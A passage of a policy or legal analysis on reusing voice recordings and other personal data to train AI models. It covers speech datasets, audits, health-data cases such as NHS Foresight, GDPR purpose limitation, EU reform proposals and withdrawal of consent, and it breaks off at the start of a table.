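The first is VCTK, which researchers at the University of Edinburgh recorded in the early 2010s. About 110 English speakers with various accents each read around 400 sentences, mostly from the Glasgow newspaper *The Herald*. The initials refer to the university's Voice Cloning Toolkit. According to the published description, the corpus was originally for building text-to-speech systems that can adapt to a new speaker. The description includes a note that the newspaper's owner gave permission for the text, but not what the speakers agreed to.

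Edinburgh released the recordings under an open licence that allows commercial use if the user credits the source. DeepMind trained its speech generator WaveNet on 44 hours of them in 2016, and later systems such as VITS and YourTTS also used them. A speaker who knew the project's purpose has little ground for objecting to synthesis in general. But the synthetic voices of the time were much less convincing, and a speaker who agreed to help a university laboratory may not have expected that anyone in the world could download their voice.

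The second source is LibriVox, where volunteers have been reading out-of-copyright books since 2005. LibriVox tells its readers that they are placing their recordings in the public domain and that anyone may use them for any purpose, including to sell them. Researchers then built one dataset on another:

- LibriSpeech (2015) contains about 1,000 hours of readings, selected for training speech recognition.
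- LibriTTS (2019) contains 585 hours by 2,456 speakers, prepared by a team mostly from Google for speech synthesis.
- Libri-Light (2019) contains about 60,000 hours. Microsoft used it to train VALL-E, which in 2023 could imitate a new speaker from a three-second clip.

The licence for LibriSpeech and LibriTTS requires credit but allows commercial use. Copyright law required no further permission from the readers, because they had already given up their copyright.

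Developers have a better case here than with Ruth's "for any purpose in any medium". LibriVox readers chose to give their recordings away rather than sell a performance, and LibriVox explained plainly that strangers could use the recordings as they liked. A reader who joined in 2006 couldn't have foreseen VALL-E, but an open-ended gift can cover later inventions. Doubt remains about replicas, because giving up copyright in a recording does not clearly give up every claim over one's voice.

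That doubt is greatest for LJSpeech, a dataset of about 24 hours of speech from a single LibriVox volunteer. A model trained only on LJSpeech produces speech in her voice. Her voice has become one of the standard voices in speech research, and researchers around the world have in effect made digital replicas of it.

### Audits of audio datasets

*Sound Check* (Agnew, Barnett and colleagues, 2025; preprint October 2024) seems to be the largest audit of such collections so far. The researchers reviewed AI papers posted between May 2023 and May 2024 about music, speech and other sounds, and found 175 datasets. Two of the researchers independently checked how each dataset's creators had obtained the audio and whether it probably infringed copyright.

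Of the 80 speech datasets, 24% were scraped and at least 20% probably infringed copyright. Researchers relied heavily on volunteers. LibriVox or datasets derived from it appeared in 35 of the 59 speech papers, VCTK in 14, and LJSpeech in nine.

Agnew and colleagues then examined nine representative datasets more closely. VCTK, LibriVox and Mozilla Common Voice, another collection of volunteers' readings, had licences that allow almost any use. The other six contained material whose terms could restrict training or commercial use. One of these, Google's AudioSet, links to two million ten-second YouTube clips. Many were over ten years old and had fewer than 1,000 views, and some showed children talking to the camera. Hardly anyone would have found a family video with 40 views before AudioSet listed it, even though it was technically public.

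The audit concludes that creators probably did not know about or consent to much of this reuse. That is a reasonable inference from scraping and licence terms, but the auditors did not ask the speakers. The audit also covers only what researchers disclose. Its 80 speech datasets total about 574,000 hours, 400,000 of them recordings of the European Parliament. By comparison, Google trained a single speech recognition model, BigSSL, on a million hours of YouTube audio. Of the 77 proprietary datasets in the review, 79% were never released, so outsiders can't check them.

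A later audit by Longpre and colleagues, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (December 2024), covered nearly 4,000 public datasets. Fewer than a third had restrictive licences of their own, but over 80% of the source content in widely used text, speech and video datasets had restrictions on commercial use. A developer who reads only a dataset's licence can easily miss a limit that the original creators set.

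### A clinical photograph and a crisis line

Some data reaches developers even though the person gave it in confidence. In September 2022, Ars Technica reported that an artist who goes by Lapine had found two photographs of her face in LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion links to online pictures with their captions. Developers had used parts of the list to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion. Lapine's doctor had taken the photographs in 2013 while treating her for a genetic condition. She said she had signed a form that allowed their use only in her medical file.

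The doctor died in 2018, and Lapine suspected that someone had taken the files from his practice. LAION, which compiled the list, does not host the pictures themselves. One of its engineers said the best way to remove a picture was to ask the website hosting it. That would take the picture offline but would not delete the copies developers had already downloaded. Ars Technica's reporter found thousands of similar medical photographs in the collection.

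Even a generous reading of Lapine's consent does not cover this use. Her limit was clear, but it was on a form in a doctor's office, and a scraping program collects only the picture and the words next to it. Finding a picture on an open website is weak evidence that the person in it agreed to appear there, especially if the picture looks clinical.

Crisis Text Line, an American charity whose volunteers counsel people by text message, had published terms that mentioned data sharing. In January 2022, Politico reported that the charity had shared anonymised conversations with Loris, a for-profit company it had created. According to the report, Loris used what it learned from them to build customer-service software. The charity owned part of Loris and expected to receive some of its revenue.

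The charity said in its defence that it had removed personal details, that texters had agreed to its terms, and that the income could support its counselling. The terms ran to more than 50 paragraphs, and texters received a link to them at the start of the conversation. Someone who is thinking about suicide can't reasonably be expected to read them. Within days of the report, the charity stopped sharing data with Loris and asked it to delete what it had. danah boyd, a researcher on the charity's board, later wrote that the board had been wrong to allow the arrangement.

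Texters had confided in a counsellor, and they could object to a company selling products based on those conversations even if nobody could identify the writers. Anonymity therefore did not resolve the main complaint, just as it would not have resolved the Havasupai's.

### Foresight and the COVID-19 records

The most important dispute over patients' data in a generative model concerns Foresight. Researchers at University College London and King's College London built it with NHS England, which runs the English health service. It works like a language model for medical histories, predicting the next event from the earlier ones. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* says the training data covered about 57 million people and more than 10 billion events between November 2018 and December 2023.

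During the pandemic, GPs (family doctors) supplied patient records to the NHS for COVID-19 planning and research. Each GP practice legally controls the records it holds (Ali, 2026, *Data sovereignty and stewardship*). After the researchers publicised Foresight in May 2025, a joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) said it had not known that the GP data was being used to train an AI model. It asked for a pause and for NHS England to refer itself to the Information Commissioner (RCGP, 2025). By 4 June, NHS England had paused the project (Digital Health, 2025, *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern*).

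The researchers' case rests partly on fairness. A model trained on data from a few hospitals learns little about rare diseases and small minorities, so its predictions may be worse for patients in these groups. pharmaphorum's *AI trained on NHS data 'may predict ill health in advance'* quotes one of the researchers, who argues that the AI must be trained on data from patients with every condition if it is to benefit them all. Data from volunteers alone would leave out many of these patients.

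Security was also unusually strict. The records had no names or addresses, and both the data and the trained model stayed inside NHS England's secure computing environment. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied computing power but could not see the data or use the model. Still, according to ZME Science, NHS England's director of data access, Michael Chapman, told reporters that with such rich health data it was hard to be completely certain that nobody could be identified.

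The critics object mainly to the purpose of the work. The campaign group medConfidential (2025) complained to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) that the researchers had extended a pandemic project to cover other work. The researchers can reply that COVID-19 affects people differently depending on their other illnesses, so a model needs the whole record to predict its effects. That is a good reason for using more than COVID-19 diagnoses. But the UCLH Biomedical Research Centre announced that the model could predict heart attacks and new diagnoses in general, and NHS England's page lists uses "beyond COVID-19-related research" among the next steps.

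A limit on purpose is harder to apply to a general model. An ordinary COVID-19 study produces findings about COVID-19, but Foresight learns from everything in the records, so the same trained model could predict COVID-19 complications or heart attacks. After training, the limit can apply only to the questions researchers ask the model, and patients have to trust someone to enforce it.

Patients had little say in how their records were used. According to ZME Science, those who had opted out of sharing their GP records were excluded, but the opt-out did not cover hospital visits, vaccination records or national registries.

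The researchers published a preprint about Foresight in August 2026, and the project was still on hold when medConfidential later wrote about it in *The Adolescent Health Study*. According to the preprint, they had trained several versions of the model, including on the full dataset, and had begun to evaluate its predictions when they lost access. They had not yet asked to take any results out of the secure environment. In *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), medConfidential asks what the project's earlier claims of success were based on. That is a fair question about the publicity, but a project stopped halfway would be expected to have unreleased results, and they don't show that the model failed.

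According to medConfidential, a group openly hostile to Foresight, the ICO found that NHS England was legally responsible for the data and accepted its assurance that Foresight was a COVID-19 project, although the team had not followed NHS England's own rules. The ICO's reasoning is hard to check because in September 2025 it released only part of its correspondence with NHS England about the project.

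Since February 2026, NHS England has been able to pass the same GP data to approved studies whose participants gave explicit consent, according to its transparency notice (2026). medConfidential sees even this as a broken promise, because GPs collected the data for the pandemic only. The new route is easier to defend than Foresight, since the participants have at least agreed to share their records. It could not provide the data for a model of the whole population, because most people have not joined such a study.

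### Keeping the model with the data

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American medical research, lets approved researchers use "controlled-access" genomic data from participants in earlier studies. In 2025, it adopted stricter rules for generative models trained on this data. Researchers may not share such a model with people who lack approval or keep it after their project ends. The NIH is concerned that the model may have memorised parts of its training data and could reveal them to anyone who has a copy.

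The rule treats the trained model much like the data. It doesn't require new consent from participants, but it prevents one approved use from leading to many unapproved ones. Foresight's secure environment also prevented this. VCTK and LibriVox have no comparable barrier, so volunteers cannot limit who uses their recordings or what they build with them.

Restricting access to a model makes it harder for other scientists to check it or build on it. The restriction protects nobody if the model has memorised no personal information, but developers cannot yet reliably prove that this is the case.

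### What participants say they want

Surveys give some support to broad consent. Sanderson and colleagues (2017) asked 13,000 people at 11 American health systems whether they would join a biobank, a store of samples and records for research. They randomly varied the kind of consent and data sharing they described. About 66% were willing to join, and the proportion hardly changed with the kind of consent. This suggests many people don't insist on approving each type of study, though the survey did not cover generative AI.

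Who uses the data seems to matter more. Aggarwal and colleagues (2021) surveyed 408 patients at a large British teaching hospital. About 87% supported AI research on health data at universities, provided that researchers dealt with concerns about privacy and consent. While 78% were comfortable sharing their data with the NHS, only 26% were comfortable sharing it with technology companies. Broad consent that doesn't specify whether companies can use the data therefore omits something most of these patients cared about.

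Trust is also limited when hospitals use AI themselves. In a survey of 2,039 American adults, published in 2025, Nong and Platt found that about 66% had little trust in their health system to use AI responsibly. None of the three surveys included a question about whether a developer could train a speech model on participants' recordings, so they don't show how many people in Ruth's position would agree.

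People's actions are better evidence than their answers to hypothetical questions. In England, about 60,000 more patients opted out of sharing their NHS data over four months in 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt out*). The health minister blamed mistrust of Palantir, an American software company that supplies the NHS, and not AI training. But patients can't opt out of sharing data with Palantir alone, so medical researchers unconnected to the company lose these patients' data too.

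## Purpose limitation in data protection law

Foresight's critics complained that NHS England had received records for one purpose and used them for another. The EU's GDPR, adopted in 2016, restricts such reuse through a rule called purpose limitation. Article 5(1)(b) requires organisations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to process it further in ways incompatible with those purposes. The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since amended its own version.

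"Processing" means almost anything an organisation does with personal data, including training a model on Ruth's recording. The rule applies to the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. The publisher is a controller, and so is the software company once it uses the files for its own product.

Purpose limitation protects people whether or not they consented. But it does not ban all reuse, as Funta and Kohlenz (2026) stress in a study of machine learning under the GDPR. Whether reuse is allowed depends largely on how different the new purpose is from the original one.

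### A purpose and a lawful basis

Controllers need more than a purpose. They also need a lawful basis for processing the data at all, and Article 6(1) lists six:

- the person's consent;
- a contract with the person;
- a legal obligation;
- someone's vital interests;
- a public task; and
- the legitimate interests of the controller or somebody else, unless the person's own interests and rights override them.

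Ruth's publisher probably relies on its contract with her as the lawful basis for processing her data. In a 2023 case about Facebook, the EU Court of Justice held that processing on this basis must be objectively indispensable to the contract. A publisher can record and sell a novel without training a speech model, so the narration contract gives it no lawful basis for training one.

A sweeping consent clause would do little to satisfy purpose limitation. In a 2013 opinion, the Article 29 Working Party, which represented the EU's national data protection regulators until 2018, gave "marketing purposes" and "future research" as examples of descriptions that are usually too vague without more detail. The opinion interpreted the GDPR's predecessor, a directive with almost the same wording on this point. By that standard, "for any purpose in any medium" hardly states a purpose, though it could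 be a valid copyright licence.

### How the compatibility test works

A controller that wants to use old data for a new purpose normally has to carry out the compatibility test in Article 6(4). It must take into account:

1. any link between the original purpose and the new one;
2. the context in which it collected the data, especially its relationship with the person;
3. the nature of the data, especially whether it belongs to a specially protected category, such as health data;
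4. the possible consequences for the person; and
5. safeguards, such as encryption or pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).

The controller can skip the test if the person consents to the new use, if the use is for scientific research, or if certain laws provide for it, as the Law Society of Ireland's *Subjects’ data and GDPR* explains. If the new purpose passes the test, the controller needs no second lawful basis, according to Recital 50, an explanatory passage at the start of the GDPR.

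The five factors have no fixed weights. Helbing, in *Change of Purpose (Article 6(4) GDPR)*, suggests that the test gets stricter as the consequences for the person become more serious. By contrast, Bird & Bird's *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action* says that meeting even one factor may be enough. That seems too generous, because the controller has to consider all five, and a close link between the original and new purposes would not excuse serious harm.

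In the leading case, Digi, a Hungarian internet and television provider, copied customers' data into a test database in 2018 while it looked for the cause of a technical fault. It fixed the fault but did not delete the copy. More than a year later, an ethical hacker told Digi that he had been able to access the data of about 322,000 customers. Digi fixed the vulnerability, deleted the database and reported the breach to the Hungarian regulator, which fined it around €270,000.

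In October 2022 the Court of Justice of the EU held that a company may copy its customers' data into a test database if the copying is compatible with the purpose for which it collected the data. There must be a "concrete, logical and sufficiently close link" between the two purposes, and the new use must not depart from what customers legitimately expect. Digi, the company in the case, had collected the data to provide a service under its contracts. Errors in the customer database could disrupt that service, so the judges saw a concrete link between the contracts and the tests, although they left the final assessment to the Hungarian court. The company may not keep the copy for longer than the tests require.

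A use similar to the original one can still be unlawful if the data goes to a different company. The Royal Free hospital trust in London gave DeepMind, Google's AI company, the records of about 1.6 million patients to test an app that warned doctors of kidney injuries. The app did not use AI. In 2017 the ICO, the British regulator, found that the trust had broken the data protection law then in force, partly because patients would not reasonably have expected this use of their records.

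### Data collected with consent

Suppose Ruth also took part in the university's accent study, and the university's lawful basis was her consent. The compatibility test is much less useful to a controller in this position.

Article 6(4) does not explicitly address data originally collected with consent. Regulators have mostly filled the gap with a stricter rule. The 2020 guidelines on consent from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which replaced the Working Party in 2018, require a controller that relies on consent to ask again before using the data for another purpose, unless a different lawful basis fits the situation better. They also warn controllers not to switch to legitimate interest if the consent turns out to be invalid.

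Consent under the GDPR must be specific. If Ruth agrees to a study of accents and the university may then use her data for anything it considers compatible with that study, she has less say over its use than she thought. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, notes that a person in her position had no chance to consent to the new use, object to it or even comment on it.

People can also withdraw consent at any time, and the university should not be able to remove that right by choosing a new lawful basis once it has the recording. The main doubt is about research, because the GDPR treats it as a compatible purpose.

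### When a voice is biometric data

The third factor in the test is the nature of the data. Article 9 prohibits controllers from processing special categories of data, such as data about health or ethnic origin, unless an exception applies. The exception most relevant to a narrator is explicit consent. Biometric data is a special category only if the controller processes it "for the purpose of uniquely identifying" someone.

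An ordinary recording of Ruth is therefore not special category data merely because her friends would recognise it, but a voiceprint that a bank uses to check whether a caller is Ruth falls under Article 9. In its 2021 guidelines on voice assistants, the EDPB called voice data inherently biometric but likewise applied Article 9 when a controller uses it to identify someone.

The result may differ from that in Illinois, where the dispute is mostly about whether the measurements could identify the speaker. Under Article 9, the controller's purpose matters. A developer that runs Ruth's clips through a speaker encoder only to keep voices apart in training is not trying to find out who she is, so this part of Article 9 probably does not apply. It probably does apply if the developer compares the same 192 numbers with a live reading to confirm that the customer is Ruth.

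A recording can also fall under Article 9 because of what it reveals. Speech may contain signs of Parkinson's disease, and people talk about their religion and politics. The Court of Justice held in 2022 that the special categories can include information that can be inferred from other data. This matters more for podcasts and patients' recordings than for a novel read aloud.

### Ruth's recording in three new uses

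Suppose Ruth's publisher and the software company are both in the EU. The publisher's original purpose was to produce and sell an audiobook of one novel, and its lawful basis was the contract. The table applies the test to three new uses.

| Factor | Improving the publisher's audio editing | Training a general speech model | Selling a replica of Ruth's voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link with the audiobook | Close | Weak | Weak, because the replica reads other texts |
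| Context | Narrators expect publishers to edit | Ruth dealt with a publisher, not a software company | The same, and she was paid for one reading |
| Nature of the data | Ordinary recording | Ordinary recording and measurements of her voice | The same, with Article 9 applying if the company verifies her identity |
| Consequences for Ruth | Almost none | Small, though the model may compete with narrators | Lost work, and words she never spoke |
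| Safeguards | Keep the copies in-house and delete them after use | Remove her name and block output that resembles her | Limit what customers can generate |
| Likely result | Compatible | Probably incompatible | Incompatible |

In the first case, the publisher uses Ruth's ten hours of recordings to test new settings for the software that removes breaths and mouth clicks from its audiobooks. This is close to *Digi*. The publisher collected the recordings to sell a clean audiobook, and better editing serves the same purpose. Ruth would expect an engineer to work on her files, and the test does not affect her. The publisher should still delete the test copies when it has finished, which Digi forgot to do.

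The answer would probably be the same if the publisher trained a small model to detect misread words in its own recordings, because training a model does not by itself make a use incompatible.

For the general speech model, the publisher passes the files to the software company. Selling listeners a novel and supplying a developer with examples of speech have no obvious link beyond the file itself. The publisher could argue that its purpose was always to earn money from the recording, but then almost every commercial reuse would be compatible and the word "specified" would mean little. The context also counts against the publisher, unless narrators widely knew of such deals when Ruth made the recording. If she made it after the Findaway dispute, the publisher can say that she had heard of them, but the narrators' anger doesn't suggest that they found the practice acceptable.

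The developer's best arguments concern the fourth and fifth factors. Ruth's files make up at most 0.02% of the training data in the collections described earlier, and a developer can remove her name and prevent the model from producing a voice like hers. These arguments would make the use compatible if harm to the individual were the only consideration. But *Digi* also requires a sufficiently close link, and safeguards do not create one. A court could reasonably disagree, since the Court of Justice has not yet applied the test to a generative model.

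The replica fails more clearly, and safeguards do little to help. The company can label the output as synthetic and ban offensive scripts, but its product is still a voice that people recognise as hers. Giving the replica another name does little to pseudonymise it, because the voice still identifies her.

An incompatible purpose may still be allowed if the person consents to it. The publisher can write to Ruth, describe the replica and ask for her consent. It already has her address, so this would take little effort.

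### Legitimate interest and the Cologne ruling

Developers rarely ask for consent to general training and usually rely on legitimate interest instead. The interest must be legitimate, the processing must be necessary for it, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not override it. People can also object under Article 21, and the developer must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds for continuing.

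In 2024 the Court of Justice accepted that a commercial interest could be legitimate if it was lawful. The case concerned the Dutch tennis association, which had sold members' details to sponsors, including a gambling company. But the court pointed out that the association could have told its members beforehand and asked whether they agreed. That made it harder to argue that selling the details without asking was necessary, and Ruth's publisher has the same difficulty.

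The best authority for developers is a ruling of the Higher Regional Court of Cologne on 23 May 2025. The court refused a request by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a German consumer organisation, to stop Meta from training AI on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram. Meta planned to start training four days later. The judges accepted that developing AI was a legitimate interest and saw no less intrusive way to do it that would be equally effective. In their view, users' interests did not outweigh Meta's because the posts were already public, Meta would remove direct identifiers such as names and email addresses, and it had told users how to object or make their posts private. The ruling is consistent with the EDPB's 2024 opinion on AI models, which accepts legitimate interest as a possible basis for training.

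Developers can fairly conclude from this that EU law does not require individual consent for all general training. But the judges made only a preliminary assessment, in urgent proceedings, and other European courts do not have to follow it. The safeguards were also central to their reasoning. Ruth received no notice that her publisher was handing over her recording, so she could not object beforehand. The case also did not involve selling a replica of any particular user.

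A lawful basis would not by itself make the publisher's new purpose compatible with the old one. The Working Party warned in 2013 that purpose limitation would mean very little if a controller could justify an incompatible use simply by identifying another legitimate interest. A publisher that reuses its own archive therefore needs both a compatible purpose and a lawful basis. A company that collects recordings from the web can say that training was its purpose from the start, and the dispute is then mainly about its lawful basis.

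### Can commercial developers call it research?

Under an exception in Article 5(1)(b), further processing for scientific research does not count as incompatible with the original purpose if the controller follows Article 89(1). That article requires safeguards, especially against using more personal data than the research needs. Researchers should use pseudonymised data, or data that no longer identifies people, when that is enough for the research.

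Researchers often cannot fully describe their purposes when they collect data. Under Recital 33, people should therefore be able to give broad consent to certain areas of research, as long as the researchers keep to recognised ethical standards. Ruth could then agree to "research on speech" without approving each study, but this does not make "developing AI" an area of research.

Scientific research can include work by companies, since Recital 159 covers technological development and privately funded research. The EDPB (2026) published draft guidelines in April 2026 with six factors for deciding whether an activity qualifies. If a project meets all six, controllers may presume that it is scientific research; otherwise, they have to justify the claim. The factors include a systematic method, ethical standards, independence and a potential contribution to knowledge or society's well-being,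 according to DLA Piper (2026). The regulators accept that research may aim at a profit but say that the concept must not be stretched beyond its ordinary meaning. In their examples, as reported by Hogan Lovells, a drug company's clinical trial can qualify, but a retailer's analysis of its sales to improve its marketing cannot.

Developing a speech model for sale falls between these. Suppose the software company wants to find out how much audio a model needs to learn an accent. It writes a research plan, gets an ethical review, and publishes its methods and results so that others can check them. This could well be scientific research, even though the company hopes to profit. If its engineers instead use Ruth's files to make a product sound better and keep the results secret, the company has little claim to the exception, though the work may be just as difficult technically.

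A model trained for research can later become a product. The presumption covers the research, but selling a voice service is a separate purpose that needs its own justification. Otherwise, a company could avoid purpose limitation by asking a university to train the model first. A replica of Ruth is even harder to defend as research, although a laboratory might need to make one to test a detector of cloned voices.

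The UK's test for research is looser than the EU's. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 covers any research that can "reasonably be described as scientific", whether commercial or not. A developer may therefore find it somewhat easier to qualify in the UK than in the EU. Stephenson Harwood suggests that organisations subject to both regimes may need to assess their projects twice.

### When "developing AI" is too vague

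The software company still has to describe its own purpose. "Developing AI" could mean transcribing interviews for deaf people, identifying callers or cloning Ruth's voice, and she would probably feel differently about each.

The French data protection regulator recognises that developers of general models cannot list every future application, so its guidance requests a description of the type of model and what it could foreseeably do. For example, it is specific enough to describe a voice recognition model that can determine a speaker's language, age and sex, but not a "generative AI model" with no stated abilities. The standard is fairly undemanding because one careful sentence can satisfy it, but that sentence has to mention the abilities that people might object to. If the software company's model can imitate a voice from three seconds of audio, describing it only as "a model that produces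 natural speech" omits its most important ability.

In its 2024 consultation on generative AI guidance, the ICO treated training a general model and building a product on it as separate purposes, each needing its own explanation. It thought developers who describe their purpose only as developing a generative model would struggle to explain what they were doing with the data. They would then have trouble showing that they needed all of it, or that their interests outweighed those of the people concerned.

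On this approach, Ruth might have no good objection to the company training a general model, but a very strong one to it then adapting that model to her voice. The adaptation serves a new purpose, even if both steps use the same files and happen in the same week.

Developers can argue that general models are useful because nobody knows everything they will do. That is a good reason not to demand a complete list of a model's abilities, but it doesn't justify leaving out the ones a company already plans to sell.

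### The EU's unfinished reform

EU lawmakers are considering whether to make AI training easier. On 19 November 2025 the Commission published the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. Its data protection part, set out in the Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), would add Article 88c to the GDPR. ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* explains that this article would confirm that developers can rely on legitimate interest to build and run AI systems. Another change would create an exception for special category data that ends up in training sets. The law firm Osborne Clarke regards the proposals as a welcome clarification rather than a fundamental change of policy.

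In April 2026, the member states' governments, meeting in the Council of the EU, were explicitly opposed to the new article, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. But on 21 October they approved a version of it, now numbered 88bis. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position as a whole, as Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*.

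The Council's text, as *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes it, would let developers process personal data for AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without asking for consent, but they would still have to weigh the interests of the people concerned. People could object to the processing regardless of the lawful basis the developer used. The training set could contain special category data only incidentally. A developer that found any would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's output and away from third parties.

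The campaign group noyb reads the same article very differently. *EU Member States approve “digital expropriation”* (noyb, 2026) argues that the article would automatically make almost any use of personal data "in the context of AI" lawful, including data people posted decades ago. noyb also says that the added safeguards only repeat duties companies already have, which is probably right. But its main claim seems too strong if the text refers to the existing rule on legitimate interest, because that rule includes the balancing step. The main risk is that companies and courts would treat the new article as a sign that the balance normally favours training.

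The reform would make less difference to Ruth than either side suggests. It would help the software company defend its lawful basis for general training, but it would not obviously make the publisher's new purpose compatible with the old one. A replica would still count heavily in Ruth's favor when the interests are balanced.

Under another of the Council's changes, which could matter more, pseudonymised data would not count as personal data for a third party that cannot identify the person behind it. A publisher might therefore remove Ruth's name from the files and claim that the software company had received no personal data. This argument would be weak for a professional narrator because, as with the accent study, her published audiobooks would reveal who she is.

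The Commission's package would also change the research rule by defining scientific research in the GDPR and confirming that reusing data for it is automatically compatible with the original purpose, according to William Fry, an Irish law firm. A note from the presidency of the Council of the EU says that researchers would not need to do an additional compatibility test. Stevens & Bolton report that the EU's data protection authorities support a single definition but want it to require independent work with transparent, verifiable results. Without such conditions, a company might describe ordinary product development as research and skip the test.

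None of this was law in early December 2026, so a developer that trains on Ruth's recording today has to comply with the existing GDPR. The European Parliament expects to agree its position in February 2027 and will then negotiate with the Council and the Commission. In October its political groups were still far apart, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026). In November a coalition of campaign groups was still urging lawmakers not to give up people's rights for the sake of simplification (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026).

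### The British rule

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 moved the compatibility test into a new Article 8A of the UK GDPR, which came into force in February 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Art. 8A GDPR Purpose limitation* reproduces the text. The test's five factors are nearly unchanged, but the Act also lists situations in which a new purpose counts as compatible without the test. These include research with the required safeguards and some uses for responding to emergencies, tackling crime and protecting vulnerable people, but AI training is not listed.

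The Act is stricter about data that a controller collected on the basis of consent. The controller generally needs fresh consent for any new purpose, with a few exceptions, such as some public-interest uses where it could not reasonably be expected to ask. The general exception for research does not apply. So if consent was the university's lawful basis for collecting Ruth's accent recordings, calling the speech model "research" would not be enough to justify reusing them in Britain. However, many British universities rely on their public task as the lawful basis and ask for consent only as a matter of research ethics. The restriction would then not apply, although the form would look much the same to Ruth.

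Article 8A compares the new purpose with the one for which "the controller collected the data". For the software company, that purpose is training, because it obtained Ruth's files to train on them. The publisher is bound by its own narrower purpose and must justify handing over the files. The software company would still need its own lawful basis and would have to treat Ruth fairly, but in Britain her first challenge is to the publisher's decision to pass on the recording.

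### The AI Act's duty to look back

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act will make it harder for some developers to say, as they often can now, that they had no idea why a recording was made. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have suitable practices for managing their training data. These must cover where the data came from and, for personal data, the original purpose of its collection.

The requirement has no compatibility test of its own. A provider could record that Ruth read a novel for an audiobook and still use the file. But the record would be useful evidence for a regulator investigating a breach of the GDPR, because the provider couldn't say it hadn't known what the recording was made for.

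Few voice generators are likely to be high-risk systems. The category mainly covers AI in sensitive areas, such as recruitment, education, policing and some biometric identification. Article 10 might apply to software that uses recordings to assess job applicants, but not to an ordinary service that reads out text in Ruth's voice.

It does not yet apply even to high-risk systems. The Council gave final approval to changes to the AI Act in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and they have been in force since July. The changes include later deadlines for high-risk systems.

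### Does the rule block useful reuse?

Technology companies complain that EU data law holds back innovation. BSA's *Joint Industry Statement*, which several industry associations signed, attributes unnecessary costs to overlapping and contradictory rules. Noerr's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) calls for reforms that would avoid stifling AI at an early stage. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) supports reform but argues that new wording will achieve little without changes to enforcement. It also warns that lawmakers are giving the regulators' board a larger role.

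A more specific argument against purpose limitation is that people often discover the best use of data long after collecting it. The accent recordings, for instance, might later improve speech recognition with almost no burden on each participant, but the university may give up if it has to find everyone again.

If regulators enforce purpose limitation strictly but are lenient about scraping, the rule can also have the perverse effect of rewarding companies that have the least contact with the people recorded. A publisher that knows its narrators and kept records of why it made each recording has to justify a change of purpose, but a company that scrapes the same voices from the web can say that it never had another purpose.

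Defenders of the rule can answer that it already allows much of this reuse. The university may be able to rely on the research exception, and a publisher can reuse recordings for closely related work. The GDPR does not apply to truly anonymous data, though a voice is difficult to anonymise. Purpose limitation mostly blocks reuse remote from the original purpose, which is when people have the most reason to want to be asked.

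Purpose limitation also lets people agree to one use without having to consider every other. If Ruth's recording could later serve any purpose, she would need to consider cloning, advertising and surveillance before reading a novel, and she might sensibly charge more or refuse. In *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, Berjon similarly argues that people and businesses take part in markets to the extent that they can depend on the protections.

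The reply is strongest for replicas, where the harm to one person can be serious and the company knows whom to ask. It is weaker for general training on large collections, where advance notice and an easy way to object, as in the Cologne case, may protect people almost as well as individual consent at a much lower cost. But the notice must reach them before training starts. Meta could notify its users through their accounts, and Ruth's publisher could email her, but a developer that downloaded her preview from a bookshop may have no way to contact her and little incentive to find one.

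## What can be undone after training

Purpose limitation applies when a company decides to reuse a recording, but Ruth would probably learn of that decision only once the model was on sale. By then, training on her ten hours of recording would have slightly changed some of the model's internal numbers, and nobody could find those changes by inspecting the model. Whether the limits on her recording still bind the developer depends on how much of it remains in the model and on what a regulator or court can order.

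### Withdrawing consent

Under Article 7(3) of the GDPR, people can withdraw their consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. Withdrawal does not affect the lawfulness of what was done earlier on the basis of that consent. If the university trained a model on Ruth's accent recordings in March with her valid consent, and she withdraws it in June, the training remains lawful. Otherwise nobody could safely rely on consent, because a participant could later make a finished study unlawful.

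From June, the university has to stop using the recordings. Ruth can also have them erased under Article 17, unless the university has another lawful basis or erasure would seriously impair the research. If the university has shared copies, Article 19 requires it to tell the recipients about the erasure, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

The right to withdraw consent applies only when consent is the lawful basis for processing the data. Ruth's publisher relies on a contract instead, so she has no consent to withdraw, but she can still demand that a company erase any of her data it has processed unlawfully.

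Article 7(3) does not mention trained models. A developer can argue that training was a single, completed act and that the model is its lawful result. The developer is right if the model contains no information about Ruth. Otherwise, she can answer that the company processes her information whenever it stores or runs the model, including after she withdraws consent.

Sony designed its Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), published in *Nature* in November 2025, so that participants could withdraw. Researchers use its 10,318 pictures of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas to test whether image software works equally well for different groups. Sony paid the participants and told them how others would use the pictures. Participants can withdraw at any time and keep their pay, and Sony then removes their pictures from the set it distributes.

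Revocable consent gives participants good control over Sony's original collection, but much less over what other people have already done with it. Sony can remove a person's pictures because it knows which ones show them, which few scraped collections could match. Because the set is used for testing, removing a picture doesn't require anyone to retrain a model. But Sony cannot inspect the computers of everyone who has downloaded the set, and published test results remain published. If a laboratory has adjusted a model after seeing how it performed on someone's face, removing the picture does not reverse the adjustment.

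### Four things a company can remove

A company that announces it has "deleted" someone's voice may have done any of several things.

| What the company does | What it achieves | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
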